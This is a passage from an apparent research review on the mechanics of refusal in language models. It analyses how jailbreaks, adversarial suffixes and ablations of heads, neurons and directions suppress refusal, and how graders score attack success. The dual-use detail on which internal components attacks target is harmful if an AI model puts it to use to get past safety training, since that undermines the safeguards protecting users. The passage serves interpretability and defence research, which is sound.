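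| Drop in feature strength after rewording | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal features, successful jailbreaks | 73% | 40% |
| Refusal features, failed jailbreaks | 18% | 10% |
| Harm features, successful jailbreaks | 49% | 10% |
| Harm features, failed jailbreaks | 30% | 5% |

In Llama, the successful jailbreaks weakened the refusal features but left the harm features almost intact, as we would expect if the attack acts after the model has registered the harm. In Gemma, they substantially weakened both sets of features. The same kind of attack can therefore appear to bypass the harm signal in one model and partly erase it in another.

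The evidence on suffixes is more limited. The standard gradient search failed to find effective suffixes for either model, although Ben-Tov and colleagues found some for the same Gemma model. Yeo and colleagues instead used readable suffixes that frame the request as fiction or satire. These suffixes reduced the refusal features by 72% in Gemma and 35% in Llama.

In an example from Gemma, reversing the harm features added less suppression the more a suffix token had already suppressed the refusal features. The suffix may have disconnected refusal from harm, so that changing the harm features no longer affected refusal. But refusal features that are already weak can't fall as far, which alone could produce this pattern.

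### Attention heads under attack

Features and directions describe the residual stream but don't identify which components write to it. Yin and colleagues traced the refusal signal to attention heads in Llama 3 8B and Llama 2 7B, and grouped the heads by how attacks affect them. Their results are the most detailed evidence so far that refusal fails in a few components while other signs that the request is harmful persist.

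They began with the refusal direction in a middle layer, layer 12 in Llama 3 and layer 14 in Llama 2. Since each head applies a fixed linear map to what it reads, they could calculate which inputs the head would turn into refusal signal. For example, suppose a head turns an input (a, b) into (2a, a + b), and the refusal direction is (0.6, 0.8). The head's output then projects onto the direction at

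0.6 × 2a + 0.8 × (a + b) = 2a + 0.8b.

The matching input direction is therefore (2, 0.8). An input of (1, 2) gives 3.6 whether we project the output onto the refusal direction or the input onto the matching input direction.

Adding up these input directions over all the heads in a layer gives the target for the layer before. Repeating this step back to the first layer gives every head its own direction. Yin and colleagues call this back-projection. It follows only chains of attention heads, ignoring the feed-forward blocks and the direct route by which an early head's output stays in the stream unchanged, so a head can matter for refusal without scoring highly.

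They then measured each head's output along its own direction at the end of the prompt. They used harmless requests, harmful requests that the model refused, and the same harmful requests with an attack that succeeded. To compare two sets of scores they calculated an overlap:

overlap = ∫ min(p₁(x), p₂(x)) dx,

where p₁ and p₂ describe how the scores are distributed in the two sets. An overlap of 1 means identical distributions, and 0 means that they share no values. If 80% of one set and 10% of the other have low scores, and the rest have high ones, the overlap is 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3.

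The first filter kept heads whose scores on harmless and harmful requests had an overlap below 0.5, because such heads respond to harm or to something that accompanies it. The second step compared scores on harmful requests with and without the attack. Of the 416 heads analysed in Llama 3, 80 passed the first filter and kept similar scores under attack. Another 21 scored lower under attack, and 17 scored higher. Of the 480 heads in Llama 2, 43 kept similar scores, 20 scored lower and 19 scored higher.

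Attacks suppressed only a minority of the harm-sensitive heads, about a fifth in Llama 3 and a quarter in Llama 2. More than 60% of the suppressed heads were in the first four layers, while the heads that scored higher under attack were mostly in layers 5 to 12.

To test whether this suppression could cause compliance, the team imitated it on harmful requests with no attack by subtracting a multiple of each suppressed head's direction from its output at the end of the prompt. In Llama 3, altering only eight heads raised the success rate from about 0% to 95.0%. Altering all 21 suppressed heads raised it to 99.5%, compared with an average of 4.0% for 21 random heads. In Llama 2, the rates were 83.7% for the suppressed heads and 10.2% for random heads.

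These results show that pushing a few heads away from refusal is enough to make the model comply. As Yin and colleagues acknowledge, the results don't show that real attacks work this way, because an attack also changes many other things. A more direct test would be to restore the suppressed heads during a real attack and check whether refusal returns.

The control is also easy to beat, because most randomly chosen heads carry no information about harm. Altering 21 of the 80 stable heads instead would show whether the suppressed heads differ from other heads that respond to harm. The heads' directions can also differ in length, in which case the same multiplier alters some heads more than others.

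### What the persistent heads respond to

Yin and colleagues call the 17 heads that rise under attack "safety-aligned" and argue that they help preserve the model's internal sign of harm. To see what drives them, they divided each head's score among the tokens it attended to. The original request contributed about equally to the suppressed and the rising heads, with medians within 0.15 standard deviations of zero. The difference came from the attack's text, which contributed about −1.5 standard deviations to the suppressed heads and +1.5 to the rising ones.

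This supports the view that attack tokens actively suppress certain heads, which a loss of attention to the request would not explain alone. But it weakens the case that the rising heads preserve recognition of the request's harm, because most of their activity comes from the attack text and may be a response to wording typical of jailbreaks. The 80 stable heads are better evidence that a sign of harm persists, but the study covers them in less detail.

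When the team suppressed the rising heads during attacks, average activity in the middle layers fell by 18% in Llama 2 and 14% in Llama 3, so most of the activity during an attack must come from elsewhere. The attacks themselves had already reduced it by more, from 0.397 to 0.222 in Llama 2 and from 0.0086 to 0.0062 in Llama 3. The measure ignores sign, so a head pushed strongly against refusal counts as active. The activity is "robust" only in the sense that some of it survives the attack.

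The sample limits how far these findings apply to optimized suffixes. From about 10,000 attacked prompts, the researchers kept only pairs in which the model refused the plain request and answered the attacked one, leaving 378 pairs for Llama 2 and 176 for Llama 3. The pairs also included other attacks, such as rewritten requests and long prompts full of example dialogues, so suffixes may not suppress every head classified as suppressed.

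### Attacks that suppress one direction or both

Averaging over different attacks can mislead because they don't all affect the same signals. Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) found this in *HARC* when they compared three kinds of successful jailbreak in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, using Zhao and colleagues' two positions to measure harmfulness and refusal separately.

| Jailbreak | Harmfulness signal | Refusal signal |
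|---|---|---|
| DAN, which gives the model a persona | Remains | Suppressed |
| PAIR, in which a language model rewrites the request | Suppressed | Remains |
| CodeAttack, which hides the request in code | Suppressed | Suppressed |

DAN is consistent with a bypass. The other two jailbreaks are closer to erasure, at least while the model reads the prompt. All three can change how the model encodes the request itself, which a suffix cannot do.

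The result for PAIR is the most surprising, since the model complied even though its refusal signal was active. Yu and colleagues had found that four attacks, including one of the same kind, suppress the refusal direction. The choice of layer may explain some of the difference. The two directions in Llama are most alike around layer 12 and diverge in late layers, and Chua and colleagues report their main comparison at layer 27 of 32. Arditi and colleagues had excluded layers that late as too close to the output. Chua and colleagues report similar patterns across the neighbouring layers where the directions are distinct, though.

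They also measured both signals over the first 32 tokens of the reply, using directions computed at those positions. The harm signal was about as strong for DAN and PAIR as for harmful answers in general, and it was moderate for CodeAttack. So a model that doesn't register harm in a disguised request can still register it in the answer. This doesn't show that the model recognized the harm in the request, because the reply contains harmful text without the disguise.

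Chua and colleagues left out gradient-optimized suffixes because Arditi and colleagues had already analysed them. But that analysis tracked only the refusal direction, in one small model, so it is still unclear where suffixes would fall in this table.

### The effect of studying only successful attacks

Most of these studies keep only the attacks that worked, which can make the harm signal look suppressed when it isn't. Suppose ten requests have harm scores of 1 through 10, and an attack changes none of the scores but succeeds on the three lowest. The successful cases average 2, while the full set averages 5.5. Comparing these averages would suggest that the attack lowered the scores, but it only worked on requests that already had low scores.

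Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Wrong Thing*, found this pattern in Llama 3.1 8B. They trained a classifier on the model's attention patterns to score how harmful a prompt is, then tested it on 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests, each written plainly and inside a jailbreak template. They reported AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen prompt from one group scores higher than one from the other, where 0.5 is chance.

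The templates raised the number of harmful replies from 5 to 27 in 100. The AUROC for telling harmful requests from harmless ones fell from 0.936 to 0.803, so the harm signal was weaker but still readable. Among the harmful requests in templates, the AUROC for telling successful attacks from failed ones was 0.220, which means a randomly chosen successful attack has a lower harm score than a randomly chosen failed one 78% of the time.

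Much of this difference existed before the attack. Among plain requests, the few that the model answered tended to have lower harm scores than those it refused. Luo and colleagues then examined the 95 requests that the model refused in plain form, 23 of which succeeded inside a template. The amount by which the template lowered a request's score predicted success poorly, with an AUROC of 0.421, where 0.5 is chance. The score inside the template predicted success much better, with an AUROC of 0.254. For this score, values further below 0.5 mean a stronger link between low scores and success.

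Optimized suffixes showed the same reversal, with an AUROC of 0.19 or 0.26 depending on the grader. These figures rest on few successes, since even the more generous grader counted only 17 in 100 requests, up from 11 without the suffixes. The score also comes from attention patterns, so the result may not carry over exactly to projections of the residual stream. But four other measures of the model's internal state, including how likely the model was to begin its response with refusal words, showed similar reversals for the templates.

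Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery compared successful jailbreaks with the average for all plain harmful requests, so part of the drop they report may come from this kind of selection. Yin and colleagues avoided the error by comparing the attacked requests with plain versions of the same requests. Matched pairs can still mislead if only the successful attacks are counted. An attack might lower the harm signal by 3 on half of the requests, raise it by 3 on the other half, and succeed only where the signal fell. The average change would then be zero over all requests but a drop of 3 over the successful ones. That drop may help explain why those attacks worked, but it doesn't describe the attack's usual effect.

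This selection makes suppression look stronger, so it should make a surviving harm signal harder to find. Finding one in successful attacks is therefore more convincing than measuring a drop in the same sample. Yin and colleagues' filter also requires the model to refuse the plain request, which has the opposite effect because it removes requests that the model may never have registered as harmful.

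### From a readable signal to a refusal

There is substantial evidence that signs of harm remain readable in models under attack. *Quantifying Large Language Model Attacks Through the Lens of Model Cognition* reports that simple classifiers can identify harmful prompts from the intermediate layers with up to 99% accuracy, even when the models comply. Its detector, which combines several layers, kept over 94% accuracy under attack. Yin and colleagues built a detector that reads harm-sensitive components and needs no training. On a set of attack prompts for Gemma 2B, it scored 0.976 out of 1, compared with 0.270 for the model's own refusals.

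But a classifier can use information that the model itself does not. To show that the model still recognizes harm in a way that could lead it to refuse, researchers have to strengthen the harm signal and see whether it refuses. Zou, Phan and colleagues did this in Vicuna, strengthening the signal according to how active it already was. The refusal rate for harmful requests with a suffix rose from 16% to 83%, while the share of harmless requests that the model followed fell only from 98% to 92%. However, they measured the harm signal at the end of the prompt, where it mixes with the refusal signal, so they may have partly restored the refusal signal as well.

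Kwon got a less encouraging result in Qwen2.5 1.5B, using the attack that forces the reply to begin with agreement. A monitor using the harm direction caught every attacked request without any false alarms. But when Kwon added that direction throughout the reply, even the best settings made the model refuse 40% to 50% of harmless requests while restoring refusal on 71% to 83% of harmful ones.

The claim that attacks bypass safety without erasing it is therefore well supported if it means that information about harm remains somewhere in the model. The evidence is weaker that the whole process leading to refusal stays intact, since the harm features in Gemma fell by half and some attacks suppressed the harmfulness direction itself. For suffixes, part of the claim is true by construction, because they can't alter the request's own tokens. Their success is thus mainly evidence about the later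 steps that turn a sign of harm into a refusal, rather than about how the model detects harm.

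## Comparing with components found by ablation

Adversarial suffixes show how refusal fails under attack. To find the components that refusal normally depends on, researchers can remove components while a model processes ordinary harmful requests and check whether it still refuses. If both methods identified the same components, we could be more confident that suffixes disrupt the normal refusal mechanism rather than something that matters only under attack.

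Researchers have ablated neurons, attention heads and directions. Some have found very small sets of critical components, and others have found backup components that take over when the usual ones are removed, but the same model can have both.

### Fifty neurons that set the wording of a refusal

Liu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Perturbation Probing*, searched the feed-forward blocks of Qwen3-4B, which has 36 layers and 350,208 feed-forward neurons. They summarized the model's choice of first reply token as

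gap = average score of refusal openings − average score of compliant openings,

where refusal openings include "I" and "Sorry" and compliant ones include "Sure" and "Here". A positive gap predicts a refusal. They ran each harmful prompt as written and again in a slightly altered form that made the harmful words harder for the model to recognize. For each neuron they then calculated

importance = direct effect on the gap per unit of activity × change in activity.

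Suppose each unit of a neuron's activity adds 0.5 to the gap, and its activity falls by 4 on the altered prompt. The neuron then accounts for a drop of 2 in the gap. A neuron whose activity changes by 40 but has no direct effect on the gap scores zero.

When Liu and colleagues removed the 50 highest-ranked neurons, the gap shrank by 64% on the 16 prompts used in the search and by 57% on 200 others. Removing 50 random neurons from the same layers changed it by 0.2%. Copying the 50 highest-ranked neurons' activity from harmful prompts into six harmless ones made the model refuse all six.

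Removing the 50 neurons changed the form of the reply on 80% of 520 AdvBench requests, but the model complied with only three, each time with a disclaimer. In 57% of cases, the model replaced a stock refusal with a warning that the request was illegal or unethical. Removing 500 neurons did not eliminate these warnings. Liu and colleagues conclude that the 50 neurons control which refusal format the model uses, not whether it refuses.

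Another test in the paper seems to contradict this. Removing the same neurons turned 12 of 14 refusals into compliance on the original prompts. The test covered only the first 60 tokens of each reply and seems to have sorted replies into two classes, so a warning without a stock refusal may have counted as compliance.

All three researchers work at Palo Alto Networks, whose research group Unit 42 summarizes the result by saying that refusal "does not live in a robust, distributed defense". The experiment supports this for the stock phrases, but the warnings that replaced them seem to be much more widely distributed.

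The 50 neurons are all in the last seven layers, which may be partly due to the method. The importance score measures only a neuron's direct effect on the output, so it misses neurons that act through later components. Liu and colleagues applied the same method to seven other behaviours, including arithmetic and the choice of language. For six of them, the top neurons were all in the last five layers.

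The result also varies between models. Removing the top 50 neurons reduced the gap by 39% in Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 3 4B, but had no effect in Gemma 2 9B. Nguyen and colleagues had also found no dominant component in Gemma 2 9B after two of their three training methods.

### Larger sets and other layers

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*, tested whether a set of neurons is enough to make a model safe, rather than whether safety fails without it. They gave three models of about 7 billion parameters safety training and measured how much each feed-forward neuron's activity changed. Then, as the version without safety training wrote replies, they replaced the activity of the 20,000 most changed neurons (2.9% to 5.7% of the neurons, depending on the model) with values from the safety-trained version at every token. Replacing the same number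 of randomly chosen neurons in the same layers had no effect.

Chen and colleagues report that copying this activity recovered over 90% of the safety performance, but that figure compares raw scores without subtracting the score before safety training. On an automatic safety measure where lower is safer, Gemma 7B scored −8.2 before safety training, −12.6 with the copied activity and −13.6 after safety training. Although −12.6 is 93% of −13.6, the copied activity produced only 81% of the improvement. On HarmBench, it produced 71% to 82% of the improvement across the three models.

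The training method also favoured neurons, because it only rescaled activity in the feed-forward blocks and left the attention weights unchanged. The experiment therefore can't show whether neurons matter more than heads. About 15,000 of the neurons were also among the most important for helpfulness, and replacing their activity with that from a model trained to be helpful made replies more helpful and less safe.

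Chen and colleagues' 20,000 neurons had to reproduce the effect of safety training on whole replies, while Liu and colleagues' 50 neurons had to change a score for the first token, so the two counts measure different things.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, found small sets of neurons in a different part of the network. They studied ten vision-language models (which accept images as well as text) with 2 to 32 billion parameters. For each candidate neuron, they replaced its activity on harmful text requests with its average activity on safe ones and measured how far the probability of opening with a refusal fell. They kept the neurons whose effects stood out from those of 300 control neurons.

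This gave 48 to 130 neurons per model, mostly in the feed-forward blocks of the middle layers. The different location doesn't necessarily conflict with the result for Qwen3-4B, because the two methods measure different effects. Replacing a neuron's activity and running the rest of the model captures all the effects of the change, including those through later layers, whereas the importance score captures only the direct effect. A middle-layer neuron could start the process that leads to refusal, while a late one could affect the wording of the refusal.

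Li and colleagues also searched for backup neurons. After the first search, they held the neurons they had found at their safe averages and searched again, then repeated this once more. In Qwen2.5-VL 7B, the three rounds found 76, 22 and 7 neurons. Across the ten models, the first round found only 38% to 78% of the final set. Some later neurons may have narrowly missed the threshold in the first round, since the team recalculated it each time, but a single search clearly undercounts the neurons involved.

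Removing the full set affected some models much more than others. On direct harmful requests, averaged over versions with different images or no image, the refusal rate fell from 93% to 6% in Qwen3-VL 2B but only from 98% to 90% in Qwen3.5 9B. Li and colleagues also compared a grader's judgement of whether the model had refused with a count of stock refusal phrases. In some models, removal mostly reduced the stock phrases rather than the refusals themselves, much as in Qwen3-4B.

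Researchers define "neuron" in different ways. In *Who Transfers Safety?*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) counted single rows or columns of the attention matrices as neurons and left out the feed-forward blocks. For each of several languages, they selected the neurons that mattered for harmful prompts but not for ordinary ones. Masking these neurons raised the attack success rate from 16% to 41% in Qwen3-8B and from 30% to 67% in Llama 3.1 8B, while masking random ones changed it by about one percentage point or less.

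Some of these neurons, under 0.3% of the total, were shared between English and another language. Masking only these shared neurons raised the success rate in languages other than English by 9 points in Qwen and 6 in Llama. Zhang and colleagues call the shared set the core of refusal across languages, but the smaller effect suggests that much of what refusal depends on lies outside it. Their results are compatible with those for feed-forward neurons, since each team searched only some of the components that could matter.

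### Heads that find the harmful word and neurons that pass it on

Searching for heads and neurons together can show how they depend on one another. Chu, Sun and Weng (2026), in *From Detection to Refusal*, did this in six models using pairs of prompts that differ in one word, such as a request to make a bomb and a request to make a model. They defined three groups of components:

- Detection heads attend more to the differing word when it is harmful, as measured from the last token of the prompt.
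- Safety neurons write along a refusal direction while the model produces its reply.
- Refusal heads write along the same direction during the reply.

The detection heads were mainly in the early and middle layers. To test whether later components depend on earlier ones, Chu and colleagues removed up to 5% of attention heads, starting with the strongest detection heads, and measured how much the refusal heads still wrote along the refusal direction. They did the same with up to 3% of neurons, starting with the strongest safety neurons. Both removals weakened the refusal heads, the neuron removal more so. As a control, they removed equal numbers of random heads and neurons.

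This supports a sequence in which heads gather information about harm, neurons strengthen or stabilize the signal, and later heads turn it into a refusal. The effects of removing neurons and removing heads are harder to compare, because 3% of the neurons is far more components than 5% of the heads. The measurement also covers only the refusal heads' output, which can fall without the model complying.

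The division of labour follows partly from the definitions, because Chu and colleagues' detection score uses attention weights and so can only find heads. They argue that a neuron can't detect which word is harmful because it processes only one position at a time. But a neuron at the position of "bomb" processes that word, and could detect it before any head carries the information to the end of the prompt.

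### More than one direction, but perhaps one gate

Arditi and colleagues found that removing a single direction stops most refusals in many models. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* shows that removing other directions can have the same effect. It uses gradients to search for directions that meet three conditions: adding the direction makes the model refuse harmless requests, removing it makes the model answer harmful ones, and removing it leaves answers to harmless requests almost unchanged.

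They then looked for cones of such directions. A cone contains every direction that can be made by adding a set of perpendicular directions in any proportion, without subtracting any. They tested each cone by sampling 256 directions from it, and found cones of up to five dimensions in all the models they tested, which came from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. The weakest directions in a cone became less effective as its dimension grew, especially in smaller models.

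One mechanism can produce a five-dimensional cone, so the cone's dimension does not show how many mechanisms there are. Suppose a model refuses when the projection of its activation onto r = (0.6, 0.8) is above 4, and a harmful request produces the activation (3, 4), with a projection of 5. Removing the direction (1, 0) leaves (0, 4), with a projection of 3.2, and removing (0, 1) instead leaves (3, 0), with a projection of 1.8. The model complies in both cases, and also after the removal of any mixture of the two directions. These directions form a two-dimensional cone, although refusal depends only on the projection onto r.

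Perpendicular directions may not be independent. The researchers found that removing one often weakened the model's expression of the other in later layers. They therefore looked for directions that met a stricter condition, *representational independence*, under which removing one direction does not change the cosine similarity between the activations and the other direction at any of the layers checked.

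They found several such directions, each less effective than the last. In Gemma 2 2B, removing more of them made the model comply more often, and removing four or more worked better than removing the usual difference-of-means direction. Removing several difference-of-means directions from different layers did not have this effect, so the independent directions seem to capture different parts of refusal. But two independent signals can still feed the same later step, just as two coordinates feed one projection in the example.

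The effect also depends on where researchers remove a direction. In Qwen2.5-VL 7B, Li and colleagues removed the directions that best separated harmful from safe text at the most effective layer. Removing five lowered the refusal rate by 5 percentage points, and removing 100 lowered it by only 7. They infer that safety for text is concentrated in about five directions per layer. But the model still refused most requests. Refusal may not depend on those directions, even though they separate harmful from safe text, or later layers may rebuild the signal.

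### Features that become active when others are removed

Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond I’m Sorry, I Can’t*, found more direct evidence of backups. They used sparse autoencoders to search Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B for features whose removal turns a refusal into a harmful answer. For each of 861 harmful prompts, they started with the features closest to the refusal direction and discarded those that had little effect on the probability of the response beginning with "I". This left 110 different features in Llama and 2,538 in Gemma. Removing them produced harmful answers to 70% of the prompts in Llama and 33% in Gemma.

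Many of these features, 77 in Llama and 1,656 in Gemma, were not active on the prompts for which the search had selected them. When the researchers left these inactive features in place and removed only the others, harmful answers fell from about 600 to 372 in Llama and from about 280 to 103 in Gemma. Setting a feature to zero should change nothing if it is already inactive, so these features must have become active once others were removed, and then helped to keep the model refusing. Researchers call this the hydra effect.

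Prakash and colleagues have shown that the backups can support refusal, but not that they do so on ordinary prompts, because removing many features at once puts a model in an unusual state. It is also unclear what the features represent. Automatic descriptions linked most of them to programming or punctuation, and only some to harm or violence.

### How refusal can have both spare parts and a weak point

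A model can have several ways to detect harm but only one way to turn detection into refusal. Suppose detectors A and B each send a signal of 1 when a request is harmful. A gate adds the two signals, and the model refuses if the total is at least 1.

| Change to the model | Signal from A | Signal from B | Total at the gate | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 2 | Refuses |
| Remove A | 0 | 1 | 1 | Refuses |
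| Remove B | 1 | 0 | 1 | Refuses |
| Remove A and B | 0 | 0 | 0 | Complies |
| Remove the gate | 1 | 1 | None | Complies |
| Make A send the wrong signal | −1 | 1 | 0 | Complies |

Several components detect harm redundantly, but their signals all pass through the gate. A researcher who removed one component at a time would therefore see refusal change only when the gate was removed, and might conclude that refusal is localized there. A researcher who counted every component that responds to harm would call refusal distributed, and both would be right about what they measured.

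Redundancy is even harder to detect if B becomes active only when A is missing, like the backup heads that Heimersheim and Nanda describe. B would then be inactive on ordinary prompts, and the model would keep refusing until both were removed. This is why Li and colleagues searched again after silencing the first set of neurons, and Prakash and colleagues found this pattern among features.

*Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* gives a similar account of real models. It says that although several features contribute to refusal, removing one direction still disables it, so whatever redundancy exists does not protect the model. In the toy example, protection would require a second gate that could produce a refusal on its own.

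The researchers tried to train models to have such independent routes to refusal. They found a refusal direction, removed it and trained the model to refuse without it, then repeated the process while removing every direction found so far. Six kinds of jailbreak, including optimized suffixes, succeeded 1.6% of the time on average against the resulting models. They also found several directions in these models that could each support refusal, which suggests that ordinary safety training doesn't build this kind of redundancy.

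The last row of the table shows why removing a component and corrupting it are different tests. Without A, the gate still receives a correct signal from B, but when A sends −1, it cancels B's signal. *Attention Is Where You Attack* (Srivastava and Panda, 2026) found attention heads in real models whose removal left refusal almost intact, although misdirecting their attention often broke it.

We therefore have to distinguish the components an attack acts on from the components refusal needs. In the toy example, the attack acts on A, but refusal can work without A. Refusal does need the gate, which the attack doesn't change. The gate still works correctly but receives the wrong numbers. Similarly, Yin and colleagues found that pushing a few heads away from refusal makes a model comply, but refusal may not need those heads, because the experiment changed their output rather than removing it.

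### Whether suffixes act on the same components

A universal suffix must act on something that different harmful requests share. It could act on a gate that collects the signals of many detectors, or it could cut off all the detectors at once by drawing attention away from the request. Universality alone therefore does not show that there is a gate.

Chu and colleagues amplified the output of the detection heads, safety neurons and refusal heads they had found, then tested the models against suffix attacks. Averaged over six models, the share of safe replies rose from 43.2% to 69.7%, while accuracy on four standard tests fell by 1.7%. We would expect this if suffixes weaken the signal passing through those components, but a stronger refusal signal could also outweigh an attack that acts elsewhere in the model.

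Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tripwire*, selected feed-forward neurons that were more active on harmful requests than on harmless ones, and excluded those that were also active on ordinary tasks. They argue that earlier methods, which picked neurons by their weight in a trained classifier, could not tell safety neurons from generally important ones. They then held 2,500 neurons, about 0.2% of those in Qwen2.5 7B, at their average activity for harmful requests, so the prompt could no longer change that activity. Across four kinds of attack, two of them based on suffixes, the average success rate fell to 2% or less.

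The neurons probably make refusal easier to trigger, while something else about the request still determines whether the model refuses. Zhao, Li and colleagues describe the fixed activity as a signal that the request is harmful, which triggers refusal however widely harmful meaning is spread through the network. But when they wrote the values permanently into the model's weights, the effect was similar and MT-Bench scores fell by no more than 5.3%. If the signal were enough by itself, the altered model would also have refused ordinary questions.

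*The Geometry of Refusal* connects suffixes to directions more closely by optimizing suffixes both to produce a compliant opening and to suppress one of the independent refusal directions. The suffixes greatly reduced that direction in the activations and succeeded 36% of the time, about as often as removing the direction. So an input can suppress a direction that researchers first found by intervening inside the model. But the search also rewarded the compliant opening, so the suffixes may have succeeded partly by other means. Restoring only that direction while the suffix is present would show how much of their success depended on suppressing it.

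## Comparing optimization targets, and a conclusion that depends on the score

Researchers can optimize a suffix to suppress the refusal direction itself instead of to produce an opening such as "Sure, here is", which lets them choose where in the network to suppress that direction. If a suffix optimized to suppress it everywhere defeats refusal more often than one optimized to suppress it at a single place, refusal might be spread through the network. Cakar, Guan and Kehe (2026) ran this comparison on Llama 2 7B in *Optimizing Against Safety Representations* and concluded that safety is distributed, but the result depends on how they scored the replies.

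### Five targets for the same search

Cakar and colleagues kept the standard search but changed what it minimizes. Call one layer at one token position a site. For four of the five targets, the loss is

loss = average of (projection onto the refusal direction)² over the chosen sites.

The narrowest target is the single site where the direction has the most influence. The next three are every position in that site's layer, every layer at one position, and every layer at every position. The fifth uses the single site again but pushes the projection below zero, so that the activation points away from refusal.

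Suppose the projections at one token position are 2, 6 and 4 in three successive layers, and the single-site loss uses only the middle layer. The single-site loss is 36, and the loss over all three layers is (4 + 36 + 16) ÷ 3, or about 18.7. A suffix that changes the projections to 2, 0 and 4 reduces the single-site loss to zero but leaves the three-layer loss at about 6.7.

If refusal depends on that one site, suppressing the direction there should be enough. If other sites can also produce a refusal, a wider target should do better.

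The targets overlap in practice. A suffix can't affect the request's tokens, so optimizing "everywhere" covers only the suffix and template tokens. A lower projection in one layer also tends to persist in later layers through the residual stream, so a suffix optimized at one site may suppress the direction nearly as widely as one optimized everywhere.

An earlier version of the study, the course paper *Improving GCG* (Kehe, Cakar and Guan, 2025), suggests that the suffixes also changed much more than the refusal direction. The paper measured how far other activations were from those produced by removing the direction on plain harmful requests. The distance was about 360 for the same requests without removal, and adding a suffix increased it to 390 for the single-site suffix and 430 for the everywhere suffix.

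### Results under three scores

Cakar and colleagues tested one suffix per target on harmful requests not used in the search. They scored each reply in three ways. The phrase score counts an attack as successful if the reply contains none of a fixed list of refusal phrases. The other two scores come from models. Llama Guard flags unsafe text, and HarmBench's grader checks whether the reply carries out the harmful request.

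| Results from Cakar and colleagues | No refusal phrase | Unsafe (Llama Guard) | Harmful (HarmBench) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No suffix | 0.39 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Direction removed directly, no suffix | 0.98 | 0.54 | 0.62 |
| Suffix: single site | 0.84 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| Suffix: single site, pushed below zero | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Suffix: one layer, all positions | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Suffix: one position, all layers | 0.76 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
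| Suffix: everywhere | 0.91 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Suffix: standard loss | 0.76 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The everywhere suffix has a higher phrase score than the single-site suffix, 0.91 to 0.84, and the conclusion that safety is distributed is based on this difference. The everywhere suffix also scores higher on Llama Guard, 0.09 to 0.06, but lower on HarmBench, 0.01 to 0.04.

The phrase score is a poor measure of compliance. In the row without a suffix, 39% of replies contained no listed refusal phrase, but neither grader found any of them harmful. Most were probably refusals worded differently. The standard suffix raised the phrase score to 0.76, but neither grader counted any of the resulting replies as harmful.

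Cakar and colleagues describe the everywhere suffix, which scores 0.91, as approaching the ceiling of 0.98 set by direct removal. On HarmBench, the suffix scores 0.01 and direct removal scores 0.62.

### Missing phrases and harmful content

Comparisons with human labels confirm that phrase matching is a poor measure of attack success. In *JailbreakBench* (2024), a phrase rule agreed with the majority of three expert annotators on 56.0% of 300 examples, while the best graders agreed on over 90%. In *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026), which compared graders on 100 replies, a phrase rule missed 13.2% of successful attacks and counted 53.2% of failed ones as successes. A GPT-4 grader also missed 13.2% of successful attacks but counted only 4.8% of failed ones as successes.

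We can use these error rates to see what a gap in phrase scores means:

phrase score = true rate × (1 − miss rate) + (1 − true rate) × false-positive rate.

If no attack succeeds, the phrase score is 0.53. If 10% succeed, it is 0.1 × 0.868 + 0.9 × 0.532, or about 0.57. A gain of ten percentage points in real success thus raises the score by only about three points, and a seven-point gap in the score would require a difference of about 21 points in real success. The difference between the two suffixes was much smaller than that under both content graders, so most of the gap probably comes from the wording of replies that weren't harmful.

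Those replies could include unusual refusals, such as "I think it's illegal to do so", or strings of symbols. *REFLECTOR* (2026) gives both as examples of outputs that a phrase rule counts as successful attacks. Phrase matching can also mistake a harmful answer for a refusal, since the answer might include words such as "you cannot skip this step".

There is still a case for using the phrase score here, because the study is about whether the model refuses, not whether its answer would help a criminal. A suffix could stop refusal while leaving the model too confused to answer, and content graders would count that as a failed attack. A better measure would sort replies into refusals, harmful answers and everything else, since neither kind of score separates all three.

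Content graders make mistakes too. In *JailbreakBench*, HarmBench's grader agreed with the annotators on 78.3% of examples, compared with 87.7% for Llama Guard 2. But in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024), HarmBench's grader was the most accurate of the existing open graders on 2,000 hand-labelled replies, including some from Llama 2 7B.

The two graders also apply different standards. According to *TRAP* (2026), HarmBench's instructions discount vague or very short compliance, which might explain why it flagged only 1% of replies to the everywhere suffix while Llama Guard flagged 9%. But HarmBench isn't always stricter, since it counted more replies as harmful than Llama Guard did after direct removal. With rates this close to zero, a few grading errors could also explain the reversal, so HarmBench's order is weak evidence that refusal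 is localized.

Phrase scoring doesn't always change the order of results. In *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, Tan, Li and colleagues (2025) scored suffix attacks by phrases and with a GPT-4o grader. The success rate was 93.3% by phrases and 62.6% by the grader for Qwen2.5 0.5B, compared with 68.7% and 39.9% for Llama 3.2 1B. Qwen was more vulnerable by over 20 points on both scores.

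Researchers still use phrase rules because they are free and fast. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) applies one to about 215,000 replies as its main measure, but also reports a language model's verdicts so that its conclusions don't depend on one score.

### Whether chance could explain the gap

Even if the phrase score were accurate, a gap between 0.91 and 0.84 could arise by chance. For two success rates p and q, each measured on n requests, the standard error of the difference is

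√[p(1 − p)/n + q(1 − q)/n].

The results are given as rates without counts, so this calculation assumes n = 100 for illustration. For the phrase scores, the gap of 0.07 then has a standard error of 0.047, so it is 1.5 standard errors from zero. Its rough 95% interval runs from −0.02 to 0.16, which includes zero. For HarmBench, the gap of 0.03 has a standard error of 0.022, so it is 1.4 standard errors from zero. Neither ranking would be reliable at this sample size.

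With 500 requests, the gaps would be 3.4 and 3.1 standard errors, so both would be hard to attribute to the choice of requests. They would still point in opposite directions, because the two scores count different things.

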